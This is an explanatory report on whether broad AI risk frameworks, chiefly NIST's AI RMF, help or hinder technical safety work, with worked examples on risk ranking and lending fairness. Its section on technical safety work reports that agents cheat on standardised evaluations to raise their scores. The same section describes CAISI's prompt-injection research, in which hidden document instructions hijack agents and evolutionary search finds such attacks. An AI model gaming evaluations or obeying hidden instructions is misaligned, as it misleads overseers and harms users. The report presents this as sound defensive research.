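# Do broad AI risk frameworks help or hinder technical safety work?

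## Broad AI risk frameworks, technical safety work and the question between them

An AI risk framework is a document that organisations use to find, assess and treat the risks of the AI they build, buy or run. A broad framework covers all kinds of harm, from an unfair lending decision to a catastrophe, and usually lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. The main American example is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. NIST wrote it in an open process, with public comment, and published version 1.0 in January 2023.

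Engineers and researchers who try to make AI systems less dangerous mostly use tests and safeguards for particular models. A framework like NIST's might lead a company to run tests it would otherwise skip, or the company might complete the framework's paperwork instead of testing.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as combining an event's probability with the size of its consequences. Those consequences can be good or bad, so the framework also covers opportunities. It uses a definition of risk management from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which is coordinated activities to direct and control an organisation with regard to risk. Under this definition, a model matters only as one of the things the organisation has to manage, which is one reason so much of the framework concerns policies, job roles and training.

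### Framework, law, standard, test

In the European Union, the AI Act applies to a company that sells a model for scoring loan applicants, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging people's creditworthiness. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) sets out the company's duties, which include running a risk-management system, keeping logs, providing for human oversight and going through a conformity assessment. In May 2026, EU legislators postponed the start of these duties to 2 December 2027. The duties apply because the use is on the list, regardless of how much risk testing would find in this particular model.

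The same company could seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a technical standard with requirements that an outsider can check. It has 38 controls for managing AI. An accredited body issues the certificate, which typically lasts three years, with an audit each year. The certificate covers the company's management system, so a customer learns nothing directly from it about the loan model.

The AI RMF has no penalties or certificates. A company using it picks the parts that suit it, decides how much risk to tolerate and chooses which measurements to use.

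A test is much narrower. An engineer might run the loan model on past applications and compare how often it wrongly rejects creditworthy people in two groups. The result measures the gap for one model on one set of data, but it doesn't show whether that gap is small enough to be acceptable.

The lines between frameworks, laws and tests are not always clear. Legislators can give a voluntary framework legal weight. Dhiman notes that Colorado's original AI Act recognised the AI RMF as a basis for an affirmative defence, an argument a company can raise in court to escape liability. Colorado repealed and replaced that statute in 2026. NIST also uses the word "framework" for something close to a test. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), concerns the draft TEVV-Athlon Framework (short for test, evaluation, verification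 and validation), a four-stage method an organisation can use to build its own evaluation of an AI system.

### How NIST wrote the AI RMF

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to produce the framework as a resource for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. NIST issued a request for information, took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts, and held three workshops and many small meetings. The drafts came out on 17 March and 18 August 2022, according to NIST's news listings, and the final text on 26 January 2023.

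NIST planned for the framework to be broad from the start. An appendix lists the attributes that the agency set when the work began and kept throughout. The framework was to be voluntary and consensus-driven, and all stakeholders were to have a chance to contribute. It was to apply to any AI technology and be understandable to senior executives, with enough technical depth for practitioners. NIST also wanted it to be "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive", a catalogue from which users choose. The agency therefore never set out to write a ranked list of technical measures, though users might still be able to derive one from the framework.

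### Four functions and 72 outcomes

The core of the framework divides risk management into four functions. Each function is divided into categories, and each category into subcategories. A subcategory is a single outcome that an organisation should be able to report it has achieved.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories | An example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, roles, training and habits of attention to risk | 6 | 19 | Keeps an inventory of its AI systems (Govern 1.6) |
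| Map | Works out a system's purpose, setting and likely effects | 5 | 18 | Estimates the likelihood and size of each impact (Map 5.1) |
| Measure | Tests and monitors the system | 4 | 22 | Evaluates security and resilience (Measure 2.7) |
| Manage | Decides which risks to treat, and how | 4 | 13 | Can deactivate a system that departs from its intended use (Manage 2.4) |

That makes 72 subcategories in 19 categories. Saxton's (2026) cross-reference between the framework and another set of controls, *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, also gives a total of 72.

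NIST expects most users to start with Govern, go on to Map and then to Measure or Manage, and repeat the cycle as the system and its uses change. It says the list is not a checklist, and organisations can adopt only some of the subcategories. The outcomes are short. Measure 2.7 is a single sentence, under which the security and resilience of the system, as identified in the Map function, "are evaluated and documented", and it includes no attack, metric or pass mark. An online companion, the Playbook, contains suggestions for achieving the outcomes and is also voluntary.

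Much of Measure concerns seven qualities that NIST calls the characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable: the system does its intended job and goes on doing it;
- safe: it does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment;
- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unexpected events, and recovers from them;
- accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for the results;
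- explainable and interpretable: people can find out how the system reached an output and what the output means;
- privacy-enhanced: its design protects anonymity, confidentiality and control over personal data;
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other qualities. The qualities can conflict; for instance, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse. Safety is one of the seven qualities and is fairly narrow, since a discriminatory loan decision comes under fairness and the theft of a model comes under security.

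Because the core is general, NIST expects users to adapt it through profiles, which are versions of the framework for one technology, sector or use, such as hiring or fair housing. An organisation can also write one profile of its current practice and another of the practice it wants, then work on the gaps between them.

The Generative AI Profile, which NIST released on 26 July 2024, is the profile most relevant to today's large models. It covers systems that produce text, images and other content, and it applies across sectors. Dhiman counts twelve areas of risk in it, each unique to generative AI or made worse by it, and more than two hundred suggested actions, which NIST links to the four functions. Because the profile suggests actions while the core only names outcomes, a company that adopts both gets more specific advice and a far longer list.

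### Where the framework stands in December 2026

Version 1.0 of NIST's AI risk framework is still the published text. The agency's programme page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, carries a notice that a revision is under way, and NIST (2026) listed the revised framework under "Looking Ahead" in slides for an advisory committee in March. No draft had come to light by early December. NIST originally planned a review with formal outside input no later than 2028. Part of the pressure to revise sooner is political. According to NIST, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the agency the task of removing references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. Meanwhile, NIST has started on another profile, for critical infrastructure, with a concept note in April 2026.

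The framework remains voluntary, but Dhiman writes that it is increasingly an expected baseline among US agencies and in procurement, even though the president rescinded the 2023 executive order that had promoted it.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, points out that existing legal definitions stand for now, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies still write AI. NIST has retitled its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), but the page still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. This report uses the older term, AI, below.

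### Technical safety work

Technical safety work is research and engineering that measures or reduces dangerous behaviour in AI systems. NIST does some of this work at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. A different part of NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory, is responsible for the AI RMF. The three examples here come from CAISI.

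One is the capability test. CAISI assesses what models can do in cyber operations, chemistry and biology, where the same skill can serve a defender or an attacker. A related quantity is uplift, the difference between what people achieve with a model and without it. In November the centre asked for public comment on NIST's draft on measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

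Another is adversarial testing, in which engineers attack a system to find its weak points. An AI agent is a model that acts through tools such as email and file storage. If it opens a document in which an attacker has hidden an instruction, it may carry the instruction out. To study such hijacking, CAISI built a replica of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It also built a system that discovers and improves attacks by evolutionary search, varying candidate attacks and keeping those that work better. CAISI can then compare models by how much searching it takes to break each one. NIST concludes from this work that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models hold up against an attacker who adapts.

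CAISI has also studied how agents cheat on standardised evaluations to get higher scores. This contributes to safety indirectly, because a score gained by cheating is poor evidence of what the model will do.

All three examples measure danger. To reduce it, engineers build safeguards that block harmful requests or limit what an agent can access, and alignment researchers look for ways to train models to behave as their developers intend.

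The hijacking study and Measure 2.7 both concern security, but the study is much more specific. An organisation that follows Measure 2.7 has to evaluate security, but the measure doesn't specify how. CAISI's engineers had to decide which attack, setting and metric to use, and they could have made all of those decisions without consulting the AI RMF. Nothing in the AI RMF hindered them either.

### Three questions in one phrase

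To ask whether broad frameworks "help or hinder" technical safety work is to ask three things at once, and each needs its own evidence.

*Does the text lead to good technical measures?* It does if a competent team using the AI RMF would choose suitable tests and safeguards and put the most urgent first. Anyone can investigate this by tracing an outcome such as Measure 2.7 to an actual test.

*Does using the framework lower risk?* The answer depends less on the framework's text than on what happens in organisations that adopt it, compared with what would have happened otherwise. NIST left this question open in 2023, planning to evaluate the framework's effectiveness in the future.

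A framework could draw resources towards safety research or away from it, even if nobody follows it. The evidence would be in budgets, hiring and how legislators spend their time.

The answers to these questions can differ. An excellent framework could go unread, and a vague one could lower risk at a hospital that had never kept a list of its AI systems. Legislators could also cite a framework that helps its users as proof that they had dealt with AI safety, and decline to pay for research.

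Supporters of broad frameworks can point to organisations that deploy AI but do no safety research. A bank, for example, needs to know which AI systems it runs, who is responsible for them and how to switch them off, and the AI RMF covers all of that. Laboratory findings protect people only once someone has the authority and duty to act on them. They are also incomplete, since NIST warns that risks measured in a controlled setting may differ from those that emerge in real use. Supporters can also argue that breadth guards against bad guesses, because a drafter in 2022 could not have known which dangers would matter most in 2026, and a short list of the dangers that seemed most important in 2022 might have aged badly. Organisations that take the framework's Measure function seriously also need tests, which creates demand for people who know how to build them.

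The opposing case begins with the 72 outcomes, none of which includes a named test, a number or a fixed level of danger at which work must stop. About half call for some kind of documentation. A company can therefore satisfy many of them on paper without anyone seriously trying to break its model. Users also choose which outcomes to leave out, so they may drop the expensive technical ones first. Each new framework adds to the measures proposed elsewhere. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* database already holds more than 2,200 from 47 frameworks. A safety team has limited time, and accounting for all possible harms leaves less of it for attacks like CAISI's. Anyone persuaded by this will probably prefer narrower documents, such as frontier safety frameworks, the policies that developers publish for severe risks from their most capable models.

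## Whether a framework that covers every risk can set priorities

Prioritising risks means ranking them so that an organisation with limited time and money knows which to treat first. A plain list of risks doesn't provide that ranking. A risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation is willing to bear, separates acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but an organisation may find forty unacceptable risks and have enough staff to treat only five. An organisation can also rank risks without setting a tolerance, by treating the worst first and continuing until the money runs out.

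The AI RMF has a subcategory for each of these. Under Map 5.1 the organisation records how likely and how large each impact is. Under Map 1.5 it determines its tolerances, and under Manage 1.2 it decides what to treat first, going by impact, likelihood and the resources or methods it has. A critic can accept that all this is sensible and still argue that the framework sets no priorities:

1. A framework that covers every kind of harm can rank risks only if it has a common scale, on which a wrongly refused loan and a death both have a value, or a rule of precedence, such as putting risks to life before risks to property.
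2. The AI RMF has neither.
3. An organisation can therefore follow the AI RMF and still put its gravest risk last.

The first premise is a little too strong, because a risk that is both more likely and worse than another comes first on any scale. This settles few real arguments, though, since people mostly disagree about whether a rare and terrible event should come before a common and mild one. A framework can also name someone to do the ranking, as NIST did when it gave the job to the organisation that uses its framework. Whether the second premise holds then depends on how much guidance NIST gave that organisation.

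### What NIST puts first

NIST writes that the AI RMF can help users prioritise risk but "does not prescribe risk tolerance". It advises organisations to follow the laws and professional rules of their sector and, where none exist, to define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves. NIST also concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be much use where nobody has worked out how to specify a tolerance.

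NIST's framework does more to rank risks than the critic's second premise allows. Its section on safety asks organisations to give "the most urgent prioritization", and their most thorough attention, to any risk that could kill or badly injure someone. A company that dealt with copyright complaints before a fault that could kill someone would be going against this guidance.

The rule has gaps, however. NIST uses the same phrase for the risks that an organisation itself rates highest, which may be different risks. If an insurer decides that a data leak is its highest risk, while its medical chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice, both call for the most urgent treatment, and NIST gives no way to choose between them. The rule also does not rank risks to life against each other, so a surgical robot that might injure a patient gets the same priority as a model that might help someone start an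 epidemic.

NIST also suggests that systems may deserve a higher initial priority if they are trained on sensitive or personal data, or if their outputs affect people. Systems that interact only with other computers and were trained on non-sensitive data may deserve a lower one. This works well enough for loan models and hiring tools, but less well for an agent that searches for flaws in software. Such an agent might get a low initial priority, although an attacker could use it to break into a hospital's network. NIST does add that systems with no human users can still affect safety, and asks organisations to keep reassessing them.

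All of this advice is in Part 1 of the framework, the explanatory chapters. None of the 72 outcomes in the core repeats the rule about injury and death. A company that works from the outcomes alone would choose metrics "starting with the most significant AI risks" (Measure 1.1) and plan responses to the risks it deems high priority (Manage 1.3), and in both cases it would decide which risks those are.

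### The 2022 argument over rare disasters

Rare disasters are the hardest risks to rank, and NIST heard about them early. Barrett, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Comment Template for Responses to NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* that organisations tend to overlook such events because they seem very unlikely or outside the organisation's direct responsibility. Guidance on assessing them is also less developed than guidance on ordinary failures.

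In its concept paper of December 2021, NIST described some effects of AI as "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact". It recommended emphasizing the combined risk from such effects and the alignment of ever more powerful systems. In the initial draft of March 2022, NIST replaced this passage with a rather garbled sentence, according to which some risks have a low probability in the short term but a high likelihood of adverse impacts.

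Two groups asked NIST to restore the passage within a day of each other. Schuett and Anderljung (2022) wrote *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit, and Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) wrote *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* from UC Berkeley. Both pointed out that NIST's own general guide to risk assessment, SP 800-30, already includes a "catastrophic adverse effect" on its scale of impacts. Schuett and Anderljung also feared that some organisations would engage only superficially with unlikely risks, so they proposed that internal auditors check whether the framework was making any difference.

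Others made similar requests. The Foundation for American Innovation's *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (2022) argued that COVID-19 had shown the danger of failing to prepare for unlikely events. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, wanted NIST itself to deem some applications unacceptable and to spell out in the framework what should normally happen when an organisation exceeds its own risk tolerance.

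NIST accepted part of this. The second draft, of August 2022, described AI risks as high- or low-probability and high- or low-impact. The Federation of American Scientists asked NIST to keep that passage, and it is in the final text. The second draft also included a sentence about stopping development where catastrophic risks are present. Eth singled out that sentence as valuable in a comment on the draft, and UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) urged NIST to keep it, which NIST did, with changes. NIST did not restore the concept paper's passage, and the final text contains no method for estimating the probability of something that has never happened.

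In its second draft, NIST asked organisations to measure and respond to only their most significant risks. The UC Berkeley researchers also wanted this widened to all the risks an organisation had identified, because fixing several lesser ones may be cheap and worthwhile. NIST partly adopted the change. The final Measure 1.1 covers every risk on the organisation's list, beginning with the most significant, but Manage 1.3 still covers only those the organisation deems high priority. Some of the people most worried about catastrophe therefore wanted more breadth here than NIST did, which complicates the division into broad and catastrophe-minded camps.

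### When development should cease

The framework's strongest sentence is about when to stop. In the final version, if an AI system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", its development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can sufficiently manage the risks. NIST gives three examples: significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring, or catastrophic risks are present.

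Read literally, this sets a risk tolerance. NIST treats catastrophic risk as unacceptable, less than a page after declining to prescribe what risk organisations should accept. But what this requires of an organisation depends on the word "catastrophic", which the AI RMF does not define.

Two definitions from the 2021–22 comments give very different results. The SP 800-30 wording that Schuett and Anderljung quote counts both a major financial loss to an organisation and the loss of life as "severe or catastrophic" effects. On that reading, a hospital might have to switch off any diagnostic model whose errors could kill a patient, even if the model made fewer errors than the doctors. Barrett, Gilbert and colleagues wrote of global catastrophic risks to large numbers of people. Under that definition, the sentence would hardly ever apply outside the companies that build the most capable models.

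"Present" is no clearer, because a one-in-a-million chance of disaster is present in some sense. If that were enough, much ordinary software development would have to stop. The sentence is missing both the probability and the size of harm that it needs.

The framework also doesn't specify who decides whether a catastrophic risk is present. The closest provision is Govern 2.3 in the core, which makes an organisation's executives responsible for decisions about risk. Measure 1.3 brings in assessors who did not build the system, but they can be colleagues from another team. In practice, the decision is therefore likely to be made by the people whose product would be halted.

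NIST's second draft said that in "some cases" where systems present "the highest risk", work should cease until risks could be sufficiently "mitigated". The final text replaces "mitigated" with "managed". To mitigate a risk is to reduce it, but the responses listed in Manage 1.3 also include transferring a risk and accepting it. A company could therefore argue that it had managed a catastrophic risk by accepting it. This would be a perverse reading, since NIST has just called the risk unacceptable, but the draft left less room for it. The final text is firmer in another respect, because it drops "some" from "some cases".

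The sentence is still useful, because an engineer who thinks a model is too dangerous to release can quote it to a manager, who then has to explain why the risk isn't catastrophic. Manage 1.1 gives them an occasion to have that argument, since it calls for an explicit decision on whether development or deployment should proceed. Narrower frameworks can be similarly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer's policy for severe risks doesn't define "severe harm".

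### Three risks, ranked two ways

The following example uses invented numbers to show how much can depend on the method of ranking. Suppose a company sells an AI agent that handles customers' accounts. The agent could send out wrong bills (risk A), leak customers' records (risk B), or be used by an attacker to bring down a region's power supply (risk C). The example measures all three harms in millions of dollars, which is already a value judgment. NIST's *AI RMF Roadmap* (2023) lists guidance on trade-offs between the trustworthiness characteristics among the work still to be done.

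| Risk | Yearly probability | Harm | Expected yearly harm | Matrix score (likelihood × severity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong bills | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| B: leaked records | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| C: power cut | 0.0001 | 100,000 | 10 | 1 × 5 = 5 |

Expected harm is probability multiplied by harm. By this measure C comes first, with five times the expected harm of B and ten times that of A.

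The last column comes from a risk matrix, a grid on which people score likelihood and severity, here from one to five each. Multiplying the two scores gives the order A, B, C, the exact reverse, because the scores compress enormous differences into small ones. A is 5,000 times likelier than C, but their likelihood scores differ only by 5 to 1. C is 50,000 times more harmful than A, but their severity scores differ only by 5 to 2. The difference in harm is the larger of the two, and the matrix shrinks it far more.

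People use risk matrices for everything from highway construction to terrorism, and national and international standards encourage their use. Yet *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found little rigorous research on whether they improve decisions. It also showed mathematically that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. This danger is greatest with risks like these three, where the more likely event is always the less severe one. A matrix's colours match the underlying numerical ranking only if the matrix meets certain conditions, though many users assume that they match anyway. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains these conditions, which come from Cox's theorem.

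*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for abandoning risk matrices altogether. On an ordinal scale, a 5 is more than a 4 by an unspecified amount, so the product of two such scores has no clear meaning. The paper recommends using actual quantities, with probability distributions to show their uncertainty.

Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, defends matrices. Talbot accepts that they can mislead in inexperienced or biased hands, but values them for keeping a workshop on track and getting people to argue, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. Talbot also objects that critics study matrices in isolation from the information people feed into them, much as a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose doesn't show how people use the drug. The objection has some merit, because a sensible team would notice a possible power cut in the corner of its grid whatever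 the score. The team could also mark every risk with the top severity score as urgent, including C. But it would then be setting priorities by a rule of precedence, and the multiplication would be irrelevant.

Expected harm has its own weakness, because calculating it requires knowing the probabilities. If C's yearly probability is really 0.000001, its expected harm is 0.1 and it drops from first place to last. C loses first place to B once its probability falls below 0.00002, a fifth of the original estimate. C's matrix score doesn't change, because all these probabilities are in the lowest band.

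Experience won't quickly show which probability is right. If each company's annual probability of disaster is 0.0001 and the agents fail independently of each other, a thousand companies running similar agents for three years would have about a 74% chance of seeing no disasters. If the probability is 0.000001, the chance is 99.7%. A clean record would favour the lower figure only slightly, so a company could reasonably go on believing either.

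A company could use both figures, weighted by how credible each seems. If it gives them equal weight, C's expected harm is about 5, which still puts C first. C falls behind B only if the higher figure gets less than about 19% of the weight. This is a good argument for taking rare disasters seriously under uncertainty, but it can be abused, because anyone who wants C at the top can imagine a bigger disaster. If the harm is a million instead of 100,000, C's expected harm is 100, and nobody has data to contradict it.

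Even with a correct ranking of risks, the company still has to compare how much harm it can prevent for the same money. It might be able to halve the risk of a leak, which removes 1 unit of expected harm a year, or spend the same amount to reduce the risk of a power cut by 5%, which removes 0.5. It should then spend the money on the leak, although the power cut is the greater risk. Manage 1.2 allows for this by including available methods among its criteria.

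Manage 1.2 doesn't favour any particular way of ranking risks. A company that fills in the matrix, puts the power cut last and writes down its reasons has achieved that outcome, and could achieve all the others. The critic's conclusion is therefore right about the 72 outcomes but wrong about the framework as a whole. A power cut can kill people, so by the rule in Part 1 the company should have put it at or near the top. But the company would have to read the explanatory chapters to learn this, and nobody would check whether it had.

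### Leaving the order to the user

NIST's defence is that priorities depend on context. It calls acceptable risk "highly contextual and application and use-case specific", and for most users this is true. A bank's loan model, for example, cannot bring down a power grid. If NIST had published one national ranking with catastrophic misuse at the top, thousands of banks, hospitals and shops would have had to start with a risk their systems don't pose, and might have addressed unfair rejections or wrong diagnoses only later. Each also knows things about its systems and customers that NIST doesn't. A voluntary framework that ignored this would probably have had few users.

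The defence is weaker where most of the harm falls on other people. NIST defines tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk, but the company with the agent would bear very little of risk C. Suppose the whole company is worth a billion dollars, or 1,000 in the units of the table, and can lose no more than that. Its own expected loss from C is then 0.1 a year, against 1 from A and 2 from B if it pays for those in full. A company that looks only at its own losses will put the power cut last, even if its arithmetic is correct. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as a market failure, in which companies have too little reason to reduce harms to third parties.

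The AI RMF does work against this. NIST counts harm to society and the planet, so an organisation that followed Map 5.1 honestly would record the full harm from the power cut. But several of the core's outcomes refer back to the organisation's own priorities and risk tolerance, and NIST admits that using the framework will not by itself give anyone the right incentives.

NIST probably could not have produced a full ranking of AI risks in 2023, and still could not, because there is too little evidence. Bengio and colleagues, who had guidance from more than a hundred experts, name prioritising among the diverse risks of general-purpose AI as a key challenge for policymakers. They report a lack of evidence on how to measure the severity, prevalence and timing of emerging risks. Developers, cloud providers and the companies that build on developers' models share little information, which makes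 it hard to work out which risks are the most likely or the most damaging. When a developer decides before release that a risk is acceptable, there is also no established way to validate that decision. Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026) found in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* that methods for assessing AI risk often remain theoretical or tied to one domain, without thorough testing in different kinds of organisation.

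Developers' own frameworks for severe risks haven't solved this either. Bengio and colleagues note that these frameworks rarely contain explicit numerical thresholds for risk, unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power.

NIST could rank some risks above others without precise probabilities. It could define "catastrophic", state roughly how likely a catastrophe must be before work should stop, and move the rule about injury and death into the core, where users would see it. These changes would not require a bank to consider risks to power grids.

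NIST could also narrow the scope for some users. The 2026 edition of Bengio and colleagues' report leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They narrowed it partly because other bodies, including a United Nations panel, were looking at the wider questions, so they didn't have to decide that bias matters less than cyberattacks. NIST could do something similar by writing a profile for developers of the most capable models and keeping the general framework as broad as it is now.

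## Value judgments in the framework and who makes them

Putting wrong bills, leaked records and a power cut on one dollar scale requires someone to decide how bad each of them is. That decision is a value judgment, a claim about what is good, bad or acceptable that evidence can inform but not prove. Some critics complain that broad frameworks are full of such judgments, and that engineers who can agree on an error rate will never agree on what fairness requires.

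Risk management requires value judgments about what counts as harm, how much harm is acceptable, and what to give up to reduce it. When a bank uses a model to screen loan applicants, someone has to decide whether refusing a creditworthy applicant harms that person or only loses the bank a customer. Someone also has to decide how many wrong refusals are acceptable, perhaps one in twenty. If the bank can reduce wrong refusals only by making more bad loans, someone has to decide how many more bad loans to accept for each wrong refusal avoided.

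People can agree on one of these and still disagree on another. Two hospital managers may both think a leak of medical records is a serious harm, but only one would give up some diagnostic accuracy to prevent it.

### What analysis can settle

NIST argues in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI RMF, that analysis can "highlight the existence and extent of tradeoffs" but can't determine how an organisation should resolve them. That depends on the values relevant to the setting, and NIST wants organisations to make these decisions openly and in a way they can justify. It also leaves the choice of metrics and their exact thresholds to human judgment.

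One of NIST's examples is a conflict between accuracy and interpretability. Suppose a hospital can choose between a diagnostic model that is right 94% of the time and a simpler one that is right 91% of the time but whose reasoning doctors can follow. Testing can show that the simpler model makes 30 more mistakes per thousand patients, but not whether being able to follow its reasoning is worth those mistakes.

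But the hospital could keep testing. If doctors can follow the simpler model's reasoning, they may catch some of its mistakes, and the hospital can measure how many. If they catch 40 per thousand and none of the other model's, the simpler model is better on both counts and there is no trade-off. NIST is right that analysis can't settle a real trade-off, but an organisation shouldn't assume too early that it has one.

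NIST excludes some extreme choices. It calls a highly secure but unfair system undesirable, along with an accurate one that nobody can interpret. It also writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which seems to imply that organisations should improve the weakest one first. To do that, an organisation would have to know whether a system's fairness is weaker than its security, and NIST provides no scale for comparing them.

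### A trade-off in lending

The loan model is a good case for seeing how far analysis can go. Suppose the model flags applicants who it predicts will default, and the bank refuses everyone flagged. Three rates describe how well this works within a group of applicants:

- the true positive rate is the share of future defaulters that the model flags;
- the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged applicants who really would default;
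- the false positive rate is the share of creditworthy applicants that the model flags by mistake.

It seems reasonable to want all three to be the same for every group. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, writing about tools that predict which defendants will reoffend, published an identity that shows why this is usually impossible:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate

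Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that would default. The identity comes from counting. The share of the group correctly flagged is p times the true positive rate. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken flags for every correct one, so multiplying by this ratio gives the share mistakenly flagged. Dividing that by the creditworthy share, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate.

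The table applies this to two groups of 1,000 applicants, with invented numbers. The PPV and the true positive rate are 0.8 in both.

| | Group A (base rate 0.5) | Group B (base rate 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Defaulters flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Creditworthy applicants flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A creditworthy person in group A is four times as likely to be refused as one in group B, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups. This can happen without a bug or a prejudiced programmer. If base rates differ between the groups, a model that wrongly flags some people but has the same positive predictive value and true positive rate in both groups must have different false positive rates.

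The bank could equalise the false positive rates in several ways, each with a drawback. It could ignore three out of every four flags in group A, chosen at random. That would lower the group's false positive rate to 5% and leave the PPV at 0.8, but the true positive rate would fall to 0.2. Another 75 creditworthy people would get loans, and so would 300 people who will default. The bank could instead refuse more people in group B until that group's false positive rate also reached 20%. This would turn away 120 more creditworthy people without helping anyone in group A.

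A better model for group A would be more attractive. To reach a false positive rate of 5% while catching 80% of defaulters, it would need a PPV of about 94%. The bank might have to collect more personal data to achieve this, which raises a privacy concern. A flag would also then be more reliable in group A than in group B. If the groups are races or sexes, anti-discrimination law may also forbid the bank from applying a different rule to each.

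Which rate matters most depends on a person's role. An applicant who would repay the loan cares about the false positive rate, while a loan officer deciding whether to trust a flag cares about the PPV. The identity shows that the two rates can't both be equal across groups and what trade-off each option involves, but not whose concern should take priority.

The identity also doesn't explain the base rates. If group A defaults more often because lenders have charged it higher interest, the model is accurately predicting the results of earlier unfairness. NIST calls bias in institutions and society systemic, and distinguishes it from statistical bias and from biases in people's thinking. NIST also points out that a system with somewhat balanced predictions may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities, and adjusting the three rates would not fix that.

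A bank that follows the AI RMF has to evaluate fairness and record the results. It could then choose any of these options or leave the model as it is. NIST doesn't say which rate to equalise, and it notes that perceptions of fairness differ between cultures and applications.

### Values in tests for catastrophe

Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli (2022), in *Atomist or Holist?*, describe two camps among data scientists. Atomists want to keep facts and values apart, so that scientists report results and policymakers decide what to do about them. Holists think the two are inseparable, because values already influence how data scientists work. The paper also gives critics of value-laden frameworks some support. It says that nearly all data scientists will agree that a model can't minimise two particular sources of error at once. Fewer would presumably agree that accuracy matters more than interpretability.

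Setting an acceptable chance of catastrophe is a value judgment, even in a framework that concentrates on dangerous capabilities. Critics of broad frameworks often recommend that focus because the questions there are technical. Suppose a developer has tested a model and thinks there is a 5% chance that it would give serious help to someone trying to start an epidemic. Holding back a harmless model forgoes 1 unit of benefit, and releasing a dangerous one does M units of harm.

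If q is the probability that the model is dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model is M times as bad as holding back a safe one, then releasing the model has an expected loss of q × M and holding it back has an expected loss of 1 − q. Holding it back is better whenever q is above 1/(1 + M). That threshold is 1% if M is 99 and 10% if M is 9. When q is between 1% and 10%, two developers could accept the same test results, make no arithmetic errors and still reach opposite decisions because they chose different values of M.

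Experiments can't determine M because it depends on how people weigh deaths against the good the model might do, including any lives it might save. People must weigh a false alarm against an epidemic, just as the bank must weigh a wrongly refused loan against a bad one.

Values also affect the test itself. Greene and colleagues list the 0.05 threshold for statistical significance among the shared standards of atomist data science. In a study of whether a model helps novices with a dangerous task, this threshold means that if the model makes no difference, researchers have at most a 5% chance of reporting that it does. If the study is small, they may have a much larger chance of missing real help. That balance makes sense for a company trying to prove that its drug works, but it could be wrong for a safety test, where missing a danger may be worse than a false alarm.

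An atomist can reply that the engineers should report their full results and let someone else choose M and the cut-off. That division of labour is reasonable and close to NIST's position. But it fails if no one else chooses, because the engineers will then make the choice by default, perhaps without noticing, when they pick a sample size.

Almost everyone agrees that mass death is a harm, whereas people disagree about whether unequal false positive rates are unfair when a flag is equally reliable for both groups. Researchers who study catastrophic risk can therefore mostly skip the argument about what counts as harm, but they still have to argue about how much risk is acceptable and what to give up to reduce it.

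Vagueness is a better objection to a framework than the presence of value judgments. An engineer can't test whether a loan model is "fair" until someone chooses a measure. Requiring the false positive rates of two groups to be within two percentage points of each other is just as value-laden, but an engineer can easily test it.

### What people asked NIST for

If a framework has to contain value judgments, it matters who makes them. People who commented on NIST's 2022 drafts wanted the agency to use its discretion in very different ways. Those most worried about catastrophe got part of what they wanted, including a sentence about stopping development.

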